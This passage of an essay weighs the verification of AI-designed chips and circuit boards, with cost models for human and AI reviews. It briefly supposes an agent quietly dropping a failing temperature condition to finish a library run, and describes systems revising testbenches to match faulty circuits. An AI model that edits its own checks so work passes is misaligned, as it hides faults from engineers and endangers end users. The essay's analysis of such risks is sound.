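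### When the specification is wrong

All these comparisons assume that the specification describes what people need. Sanchez Villalobos and colleagues also ran their system on the four original OpenTitan blocks, with no planted faults. It reported nine contradictions, all genuine, although six were repetitions of the same one. According to the documentation, disabling a pattern generator returns its outputs to their inactive levels, but the circuit stays active if someone disables it before the pattern finishes. A check can detect this contradiction, but someone has to decide whether the documentation or the circuit is right.

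An ambiguous specification is more dangerous because no contradiction appears. *A Progressive Approach to Synthesizable RTL Design Generation Using LLMs* (2026) describes a circuit that collects eight bits and then signals that the result is ready. The specification allows the signal in the same cycle as the eighth bit or one cycle later, but the benchmark's tests accept only the later timing. In a real chip, the block that receives the result might expect the earlier timing, and each block would still pass its own tests.

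Such misunderstandings seem to be common. *Understanding and Mitigating Errors of LLM-Generated RTL Code* (2025) found that most errors not caused by the models' limited knowledge of RTL came from misinterpreting the specification. In one case, the description was vague enough to allow two readings. The reference circuit detected any change in a signal, while the model's detected only changes from 0 to 1.

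A high pass rate can count against a design method when the tests contradict the specification. *Formally-Verifiable and Human-Interpretable RTL Generation with LLM-Guided Stepwise Refinement* (2026) describes a method that proves each design correct against a formal contract. On benchmark problems where the tests and specification conflicted, none of its five designs passed the official tests. Other systems passed more of these problems, but their designs were not guaranteed to meet the specification.

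### The same mistake in the design and its tests

The risk of a shared misreading, as with the steering chip's clock, depends on how often whoever writes the tests makes the same mistake as the agent. Suppose the agent gets one requirement in ten wrong. If an engineer writes the tests and repeats 5% of those mistakes, 0.5% of the requirements will be wrong and still pass. If the agent writes equally thorough tests but repeats 80% of its mistakes, 8% will.

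An agent that writes both a circuit and its tests does not always make the same mistake in both, and when the mistakes differ, the disagreement between circuit and tests reveals that something is wrong. *VHDLSuite* (2026) describes a model that wrote a correct circuit and a testbench containing a wrong constant. The correct circuit failed the test, and after two rounds of repair the model had corrected the constant and left the circuit unchanged.

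*PRO-V-R1* (2025) describes a system in which a language model judges whether a failed test is due to a fault in the circuit or in the testbench. If the model attributes the failure to the testbench, the system revises the testbench until it agrees with the circuit. This saves time when the judgement is right, but if the fault is in the circuit, the revised testbench will accept the faulty behaviour as correct.

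Showing the model the RTL too early can have a similar effect. *Spec2Cov* (2026) warns that this can bias the tests and leave design bugs unchecked, and recommends withholding the RTL until the agent is trying to fill gaps in coverage. Wu and colleagues found that showing their model the faulty RTL helped it find the faults in some designs but misled it in some larger ones, where it followed the circuit's behaviour instead of the specification.

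A company could have a different model write the tests, but the evidence on how much that helps is mixed. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models were substantially more likely to make the same mistakes if they came from the same developer or were more accurate. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which studied models judging other models' answers, found that judges from different providers shared errors about as much as judges from one provider. Neither paper studied hardware. Checking the design against an independent reference is safer where one exists. Verkor's engineers, for example, told their agent to check its encryption core against OpenSSL, a widely used software library that the agent had no part in writing.

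### DRCY and the meaning of a schematic

On a circuit board, the outside reference is often the datasheet. ERC does not read datasheets, so it can't tell whether a regulator produces the right voltage. Many regulators set their output with two resistors:

output voltage = reference voltage × (1 + R1/R2)

With a reference of 0.6 volts, an output of 1.8 volts requires R1 to be twice R2. If R1 is three and a half times R2 instead, the output is 2.7 volts, which may destroy the part it supplies. AllSpice's *Using AI in schematic design reviews* (2026) describes how DRCY, the company's commercial review agent, found a mistake like this by taking the reference voltage from the datasheet and recalculating the output. In another example, DRCY found that two pins of a microcontroller's debugging port were swapped.

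DRCY divides its pin-by-pin review among five agents and also checks whether it has retrieved the right datasheets. For safety-critical analyses, Dumont and colleagues run the review several times and look for a consensus.

Repeating the review removes some random errors. Suppose a system makes three runs and keeps a finding that appears in at least two. A false alarm that appears in 20% of runs would survive about 10% of the time. But a real fault that the system finds in 40% of runs would survive 35% of the time, so the engineer would be slightly less likely to hear about it than after a single run. Repetition also doesn't remove errors that all three runs share, such as a wrong answer that comes from using the same wrong datasheet.

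Reading datasheets introduces errors. *PCBSchemaGen* tested how well software could extract information on 482 pins. The software recovered pin names and descriptions almost perfectly, but the model's classification of pin functions scored 0.91 out of 1 on a measure that combines false and missed answers. Automatic checks and human repair raised that score to at least 0.99. On a board with a thousand pins, a 1% error rate would mean about ten wrong entries.

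#### The trial at a defence company

AllSpice's *How hardware engineering teams evaluate DRCY* (2026) describes the most detailed public test of DRCY, a two-week trial at an unnamed American defence electronics company. The designs had up to 150 pages of schematics, and the company held 11 reviews with 12 engineers in each review cycle. DRCY flagged 26 issues, including four real ones that the human reviewers had missed.

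AllSpice does not explain the other 22 findings. If all were false alarms, about 15% of the findings were useful. But some may have been errors planted for the trial or real problems that people had also found. AllSpice reports that DRCY sometimes misread a datasheet, used one for a different version of the part, or flagged parts that the engineers had deliberately left out of one version of a product.

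AllSpice says DRCY found all the planted errors but does not report how many there were. If there were ten, a perfect score would still be consistent with a miss rate of about a quarter. One engineer quoted by AllSpice was a little more reserved and remembered it catching "a lot of the intentional issues". The trial also could not count the real faults that both DRCY and the engineers missed, because finding those would require building the boards or reviewing them much more thoroughly.

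Dumont and three colleagues, who wrote the description of DRCY, all work at AllSpice, which sells it. An independent test would be more convincing, but there is little public data for one. According to *PCB-QA*, most research datasets on boards record defects visible in photographs, not mistakes in schematics.

AllSpice states that DRCY can miss issues and raise false alarms, does not fully analyse layouts, and does not approve designs. Its *DRCY AI* tells engineers to verify the evidence before they change or approve anything. Used in this way, DRCY is worth having even if many of its comments are wrong, because four faults on a complex board could easily cost more than reading 22 unnecessary comments. But the customer also estimated that it could cut its reviewers from 12 to nine. That would be safe only if DRCY caught what the three missing engineers would have caught, which the trial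 did not test.

### What Siemens means by "self-verifying"

Siemens' *Self-verifying, long-running EDA AI agents that engineers can trust* announces agents for chips and boards whose every decision is checked before the next step begins. This catches mistakes before the agent builds on them. As with other commercial agents, established simulation and sign-off software does the checking, so the agent does not verify itself in the ordinary sense.

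Siemens' main example is library characterisation, which means simulating each type of gate across a range of temperatures, supply voltages and manufacturing variations, and recording how fast it is. Engineers need these results before they can analyse a chip's timing. In the example, an engineer tells the agent to do the characterisation, fix any problems and ask no questions because "I am going to bed". Siemens claims the work finishes in days instead of weeks.

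Characterizing a cell library suits an agent well because the simulator measures exactly what the engineer wants to know. But if one gate fails to simulate at −40°C, the agent might find and correct an error in the setup, or it might remove that temperature from the list of conditions. The simulator would then report accurate results for the remaining conditions. Engineers would use the incomplete library in every later timing analysis, and a chip for a car might fail in cold weather. The engineer should therefore lock the list of conditions before the overnight run and review every change to the setup the next day.

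The article, by a Siemens product marketing manager, gives figures for speed and cost but not for how many errors the agent made or let through. Siemens sells both the agent and the software that checks it.

Other companies also use AI for checking. Arora and Glazewski, in *Autonomous ASIC Root Cause Analysis*, describe a system from the start-up ChipAgents in which one agent proposes the cause of a failed test and another looks for flaws in the explanation. Its top answer was right 56.3% of the time, about three times as often as a general coding agent's. That accuracy is useful to an engineer with hundreds of failures to investigate, but far too low for accepting a design. Every case began with a failed test, so the figure doesn't cover faults that the tests miss.

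### Which faults can be left to machines

Companies can already rely on conventional tools to find spacing errors, missing connections between schematic and layout, and logic that synthesis has changed. An engineer rereading thousands of tracks would be slower and would miss more. Companies can also rely on a tool to check a small circuit against an exact outside reference, if the tool can prove the two equivalent or try every input. In each case, the company has to either prevent the agent from changing the rule files, the reference and the list of exceptions, or require an engineer to approve the changes.

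For larger RTL blocks, automatic checks can find most faults but do not reliably find the rare ones. Tests from an independent source, planted faults and long runs on an FPGA all help, and an AI reviewer may find faults that these miss. Timing and power also belong in this group, because the calculations are dependable once engineers have confirmed the operating conditions. How much more checking a company should do depends on what a missed fault would cost.

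People still have to take responsibility for faults in the requirements. An agent can point out that a requirement is missing or contradictory, but no tool in the table would detect that installers will connect 12 volts to a board specified for 5. Someone who knows how customers will use the product has to catch such faults, and also decide how to read an ambiguous datasheet, whether to allow an exception to a timing rule, and whether a part may wear out after two years in a hot enclosure. For some of these questions, the only good evidence will come from measuring a prototype.

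## How much checking is worth its cost

A company can always pay for one more review, and some faults could still escape. Whether the extra review is worthwhile depends on how likely it is to find something and how much that would save. Let p be the chance that a design still has a serious fault, d the chance that the review finds it, L the loss if it escapes, and C the cost of the review. On average the review avoids a loss of p·d·L, so it pays when:

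p·d·L > C

Suppose one design in five still has a serious fault after the automatic checks, and a review finds half of these faults and costs $4,000, about a week of an engineer's time. These figures are illustrative, as are others below without a named source. The review is worth its cost if a serious fault would cost more than $40,000. For a prototype board that costs $8,000 to re-spin, the review saves only $800 on average, so the company should build the board without it. For a chip with a $30 million mask set, the review saves $3 million on average.

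The company will rarely know p or d well, but often it doesn't need to. If p could be anywhere from 2% to 40%, the break-even loss ranges from $400,000 down to $20,000. The loss from a faulty prototype is below that range and the loss from a faulty mask set is far above it, so a better estimate of p wouldn't change either decision. Better estimates matter most for products in between, such as a complex board due to go on sale soon.

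The rule also assumes that the company can survive the loss. A start-up that can afford only one mask set would go out of business if the chip failed, so it should check more than the rule recommends.

### The tenth review of the same chip

If reviewers miss faults independently, each review leaves fewer for the next one to find. The k-th review avoids a loss of:

p·d·(1 − d)^(k − 1)·L

For the $30 million mask set, the tenth review avoids about $5,900 in expected losses, but the eleventh avoids $2,900, which is less than its $4,000 cost. The company should therefore buy ten reviews.

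Ten is too many if the reviewers share blind spots. Suppose that no reviewer can see 40% of the faults, perhaps because they all work from the same wrong specification, and that each reviewer finds five-sixths of the rest. A single review still finds half of all faults, so the company would notice no difference after one review. But the later reviews are worth much less:

| Review | Loss avoided if misses are independent | Loss avoided if 40% of faults are invisible to everyone |
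|---|---|---|
| 1st | $3,000,000 | $3,000,000 |
| 2nd | $1,500,000 | $500,000 |
| 3rd | $750,000 | $83,000 |
| 4th | $375,000 | $14,000 |
| 5th | $188,000 | $2,300 |
| 10th | $5,900 | Less than $1 |

The company should now stop after four reviews. An 8% chance of a serious fault remains, which is an expected loss of $2.4 million. More reviews of the same kind cannot reduce that risk, but a different kind of check could. For example, running the customer's real software on an FPGA version of the chip would cut the expected loss by $240,000 even if it revealed only a tenth of the faults that these reviews cannot detect.

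Faults that are very hard but not impossible to find have a different effect. Suppose each reviewer finds 8% of one half of the chip's faults and 75% of the other half, matching participants' results on the hardest and easiest of Dissanayake and colleagues' Python tasks. The second review would then avoid about $780,000 and the tenth about $113,000. By the rule, the company should buy fifty reviews. The company would do better to find out why the hard faults are so difficult to find and design a check for them.

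Repeated runs of one AI model probably share more blind spots than ten engineers do, so most of the later runs may add nothing, even though AI reviews cost so little that the rule seems to justify a great many.

### Delay and false alarms

A review costs more than the reviewer's wages if it delays the project. Suppose each week of delay costs the chip company $1 million and a re-spin takes 26 weeks. A missed fault then costs $56 million, including the masks, and a week-long review costs just over $1 million. If misses are independent and the reviews run one after another, the third reduces the expected loss by $1.4 million and the fourth by only $0.7 million, so the company should stop at three. Ten engineers reviewing the chip separately in the same week would cost about $1.04 million and reduce the expected loss by $11.2 million. Reviews should therefore run in parallel where possible.

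When time is the main cost on both sides, the price of a week cancels out. A review that takes t weeks pays if it saves more time than it uses:

p·d × (weeks for a re-spin) > t

The limit is 2.6 weeks for this chip and 0.3 weeks, or a day and a half, for a board that the factory can remake in three weeks. A slow approval process could easily delay a board project by more time than it saves.

False alarms also add to the cost, and they become more common relative to real faults found as designs improve. Suppose a review finds half of the faulty designs and also raises an alarm about 10% of the sound ones. If a fifth of 1,000 designs are faulty, the review produces 100 correct alarms and 80 false ones. If only 1% are faulty, it produces five correct alarms and 99 false ones. Engineers who have investigated twenty false alarms for each real fault may start to dismiss all alarms, which lowers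 d. They may also introduce a fault by changing a circuit that was right. If each review has a one-in-1,000 chance of introducing a serious fault this way, no number of reviews can bring the chance of a remaining fault below about 0.2%.

An AI filter can save engineers' time by rejecting bad designs before engineers review them. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) tests this approach in mathematics. In its system, one step flags possible errors in a solution and another checks whether each error is real. The goal is to reject as many invalid solutions as possible while rejecting very few valid ones.

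The same approach may suit hardware even better. Suppose an agent produces 100 candidate designs, of which 30 are good. A filter that rejects 80% of the bad designs and 5% of the good ones leaves engineers with about 43, two-thirds of them good. The filter wrongly rejects one or two good designs, but the agent can usually make another for a few dollars. A mathematician who discards a valid proof of an open conjecture may have lost something much harder to replace. Hardware companies can therefore use a stricter filter, as long as engineers don't treat the designs that pass it as approved.

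### Losses that fall on other people

A company that considers only its own losses will sometimes skip a review that is worthwhile once harm to others is counted. Suppose it sells a few hundred battery-powered sensors, and an escaped fault would cost it $30,000 in repairs and refunds. One such fault in fifty would also injure somebody, with harm equivalent to $1 million, which adds $20,000 to the average loss per fault. A $4,000 review that lowers the chance of an escaped fault by 10 percentage points would avoid an average loss of $5,000, so it should go ahead. If the company were not liable for injuries, the review would save it only $3,000, and it would do better financially to skip it. The company would have a financial reason to pay for the review only if it expected to bear at least half the cost of the injuries.

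Many people would object to putting a price on a burn or a death. Safety standards partly avoid the problem by requiring certain checks whatever they cost. The cost rule can still help a company decide which checks to do beyond that minimum, and where to spend a limited budget.

### When building a prototype is the best check

For a cheap board, an engineer may learn more from building it than from another week of reading the schematic. Suppose a design has a 20% chance of a serious fault, which would cost $200,000 if it reached the production run. A prototype that costs $8,000, including bring-up, and reveals 80% of serious faults would avoid an average loss of $32,000. If the prototype works, the chance that a serious fault remains falls to about 5%. A $4,000 review that found half of the remaining faults would then avoid an average loss of about $4,800, only slightly more than its cost.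 The engineer could make the review more valuable by concentrating on faults that a few weeks of testing would not show, such as a part that wears out in the heat.

A prototype also tests the specification. A reviewer who thinks installers will connect 5 volts may approve a regulator that overheats at 12 volts, but a prototype installed on a customer's supply would reveal the mistake within minutes. Agents make prototyping more attractive because they can quickly revise the design after each test. A company could also have an agent prepare three versions of a small board and order them together, since a few extra boards may cost less than waiting for another delivery.

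Prototypes are a good substitute for review only when they are cheap and quick to make, a failure would hurt nobody, and testing would reveal the likely faults. The first boards with a lithium battery need a careful review before anyone charges it. A few prototypes would be very unlikely to reveal a fault as rare as the Pentium's, or one that appeared only after months of use, like the fault in Intel's 2011 chipset.

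Whether a chip can be prototyped cheaply depends on which part of the design is in doubt. An FPGA is a cheap way to test the digital logic, but it reveals little about the timing or power of the final layout. A small analogue circuit can be made on a wafer shared with other designs, which lowers the cost. A leading-edge processor has no cheap equivalent, so its first fabrication serves as the prototype and costs tens of millions of dollars.

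### Why designing faster may save little time

If agents speed up design but not checking, the whole project soon stops getting much faster. The Siemens survey found that verification takes about half of project time. If agents do everything else ten times faster, Amdahl's law gives:

overall speed-up = 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/10) ≈ 1.8

Even instant design would only double the speed. With six months of fabrication and testing included, a 24-month chip project would still take about 16 months.

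Krishna and colleagues conclude that agents must cover the whole process, and Verkor's agent writes and runs its own tests. If two-thirds of verification also became ten times faster and the rest didn't change, the design project would take a quarter of the time. But some of the work is hard to speed up. Simulations of a large chip are slow and expensive, as Krishna and colleagues point out, so an agent that writes a testbench in ten minutes may still wait days for the results. People also need time to settle what the specification means.

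Faster verification may also let more faults through. Using the earlier figures, suppose a chip company saves 13 weeks of verification, worth $13 million. A re-spin would cost it $56 million, so the faster verification is worthwhile unless it raises the chance of a re-spin by more than about 23 percentage points. This high limit may explain why some companies would rather plan for a second fabrication than verify for longer. The limit is much lower for faults that reach customers. If one would cost $700 million, as Intel expected to spend on repairing and replacing its faulty chipset, the extra risk must stay below two percentage points.

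### Is checking becoming the scarce input?

Some economists expect the same problem across much of the economy. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that as AI makes work cheap to produce, the main limit on useful output will be people's capacity to verify it. Their model gives every task a cost to automate, which falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow, and a cost to verify:

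cost to verify = w × t / S

Here w is an expert's wage, t is the time until a mistake would become apparent, and S is the expert's experience. That time may range from milliseconds for an error caught by a compiler to years for a bad investment. Experience lowers the cost of checking because an expert can often predict the outcome without waiting for it. But more experienced experts also charge more, and if wages rise faster than experience speeds up the work, the most experienced people cost the most to use as checkers.

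A company verifies a task when doing so costs less than its budget for checking, which is what the check is worth to the company. In the rule for reviews, that amount is p·d·L. Catalini and his co-authors use the term "Runaway Risk Zone" for tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify, where the company is tempted to use the output unchecked.

Some circuit board design decisions can be checked very quickly, while others take years. A computer can tell in seconds whether two tracks are too close, but a company might have to wait two years to learn whether a capacitor will survive in a hot enclosure. An AI agent can quickly choose both the track spacing and the capacitor. As it produces more boards, engineers will probably spend less of their time on spacing and more on questions like the capacitor's life.

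The model also predicts that checking will become more expensive if junior engineers lose the routine work they learn from. In the model, experience settles at a level proportional to the time people spend on real work and deliberate practice. If agents took over half of the routine work and no training replaced it, experience would eventually halve and the cost to verify would double. This makes Yoshioka's worry about the next generation of circuit designers more precise, but the numbers depend entirely on the model's assumptions.

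Using AI to check AI makes checks cheap, but Catalini and colleagues warn that it creates false confidence when both systems make the same mistakes, as with the invisible faults in the chip reviews. They assume that the penalty for shared errors is large but do not measure it. They also show that companies will check too little if they bear only part of the harm, and they expect AI vendors to start competing on their ability to insure the results. A design-tool vendor's offer to pay for any re-spin would be better evidence of quality than most benchmark scores, because the vendor would lose money on faulty designs.

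The weakest part of the argument is its definition of verification. Once a machine can do a check reliably, Catalini and his co-authors count that check as ordinary execution, so DRC and equivalence checking would no longer count as verification. The verification that remains is scarce partly by definition, and the model does not specify how much of a real chip project it would be. If formal tools and better simulators keep taking over checks, it could shrink even while agents produce far more designs.

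Other writers are more optimistic about AI's ability to check work, or expect something else to be the main limit. An earlier post, *LLM verification* (2025), argues that language models will help most where checking takes a lot of work, such as deciding whether code fulfils a specification. This has some support in hardware, where a model given recordings of a circuit's signals found 41 of 68 faults that OpenTitan's own tests had missed.

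*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) argues that even with perfect, effortless checking, people would still have to decide what they want. If one design decision in ten is new enough to need a person, a project with ten times as many decisions will need ten times as much human input. Better checking reduces the work of correcting mistakes, but the total human work still grows with the size of the project. For example, no check could have shown Verkor whether customers for its processor needed interrupts. Chip design may well run short of people to specify products and people to verify them at the same time, since both jobs require understanding what the chip is for.

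### What happened when software teams wrote more code

Software is the best place to test these ideas because developers have used AI for longer and leave detailed records. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, comparing each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week one year earlier. With all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, developers produced about 17 times as many lines of code. They submitted 2.5 times as many sets of changes for review and worked on 1.5 times as many projects, but published only 1.3 times as many releases.

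Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with more human effort. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one can replace the other. At zero, they are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. The estimate from the data is 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for the people who review and release it. If AI made the earlier stage's output unlimited, the next stage's output would still grow by no more than a factor of:

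(1 − θ)^(σ/(σ − 1))

Here σ is the elasticity, and θ is the percentage by which a stage's output rises when its input from the previous stage rises by 1%. With σ = 0.25 and θ = 0.5, the limit is 1.26, so even unlimited code would raise the next stage's output by only 26%. The formula holds human effort at the later stage fixed, so a company could do better by moving some of its programmers into review.

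More new apps appeared in several app stores, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise. The extra apps may have been poor, or customers may not have found them yet.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* follows 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer asked them to double their output with AI within a year. The average number of code changes per active developer rose from 21 to 44 a month. Some of that increase may have had other causes, so the study's main estimate of the gain due to AI is smaller, at 1.46 times. Total changes grew to 3.1 times their earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to review.

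The company coped partly by having people review more changes, but mostly by moving review to AI tools. The share of changes reviewed by any human fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Yet the share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise. That is mildly reassuring, but the measure would miss faults that nobody had noticed yet and code that will be hard to maintain.

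A lower rate of human review can have causes other than the use of AI. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, the rate of review by a second person differs by about 8 percentage points between AI-written and other changes, but the gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor. A few very productive people may therefore account for most of the gap.

AI can also make the whole job slower when checking takes more time than AI saves. An opinion article in the Taipei Times (2026) cites a randomized trial in which experienced open-source developers took about 19% longer with AI, largely because of time spent prompting, waiting, reviewing and correcting. The trial used tools from early 2025, and later tools may well have reversed the result.

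#### What does not carry over to hardware

The general pattern probably applies to hardware, where a faster designer also has to wait for slower checks, but the effects may differ in size. Demirer and colleagues warn that their estimates may not hold outside software. Hardware could gain less because fabrication takes months, however fast the design was. But it could gain more in some tasks, because tools such as DRC already check layouts without human help.

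The software company's response to its review backlog would also be riskier for a chip company. If a mistake costs $2,000 to fix after release, a $200 human review with the earlier values of p and d avoids an average of $200 in repairs, so skipping it loses nothing. The same review of a block on a $30 million mask set avoids an average loss of $3 million. Software teams can also track how many changes they have to undo and restore human review within days if the number rises, while a chip company would get that warning only after paying for the masks.

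Even the gain in speed may be smaller for companies that reuse old designs. At the software company, adopting AI raised output by 44% in newer repositories but by 12% in those from before 2022, and the 12% gain could have been due to chance. Many chips are built largely from older blocks, so a test on a completely new design could overestimate the savings.

#### Savings that vendors report

Vendors have an interest in selling their tools, and their figures for hardware tend to focus on time saved. A full comparison would include the cost of the tools, all the time engineers spend directing and checking the work, and any change in re-spins and recalls. Tool costs can grow quickly with heavy use. At the software company, spending on one coding agent rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month in nine months, though that is still small compared with a salary.

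Changes in the number of escapes, the faults that review misses, can matter far more than savings in reviewers' time. The defence company that tried the DRCY review agent estimated that it could cut its reviewers from 12 to nine. If each of the three engineers removed would have spent four hours on each of 11 boards, at $100 an hour, the company saves $13,200. If one board in five has a serious fault and each escape costs $50,000, the company still saves money overall unless the share of faults that the whole review finds falls by more than 12 percentage points. If an escape costs $5 million, a fall of just over a tenth of a percentage point cancels the saving, and a two-week trial could not detect a change that small.
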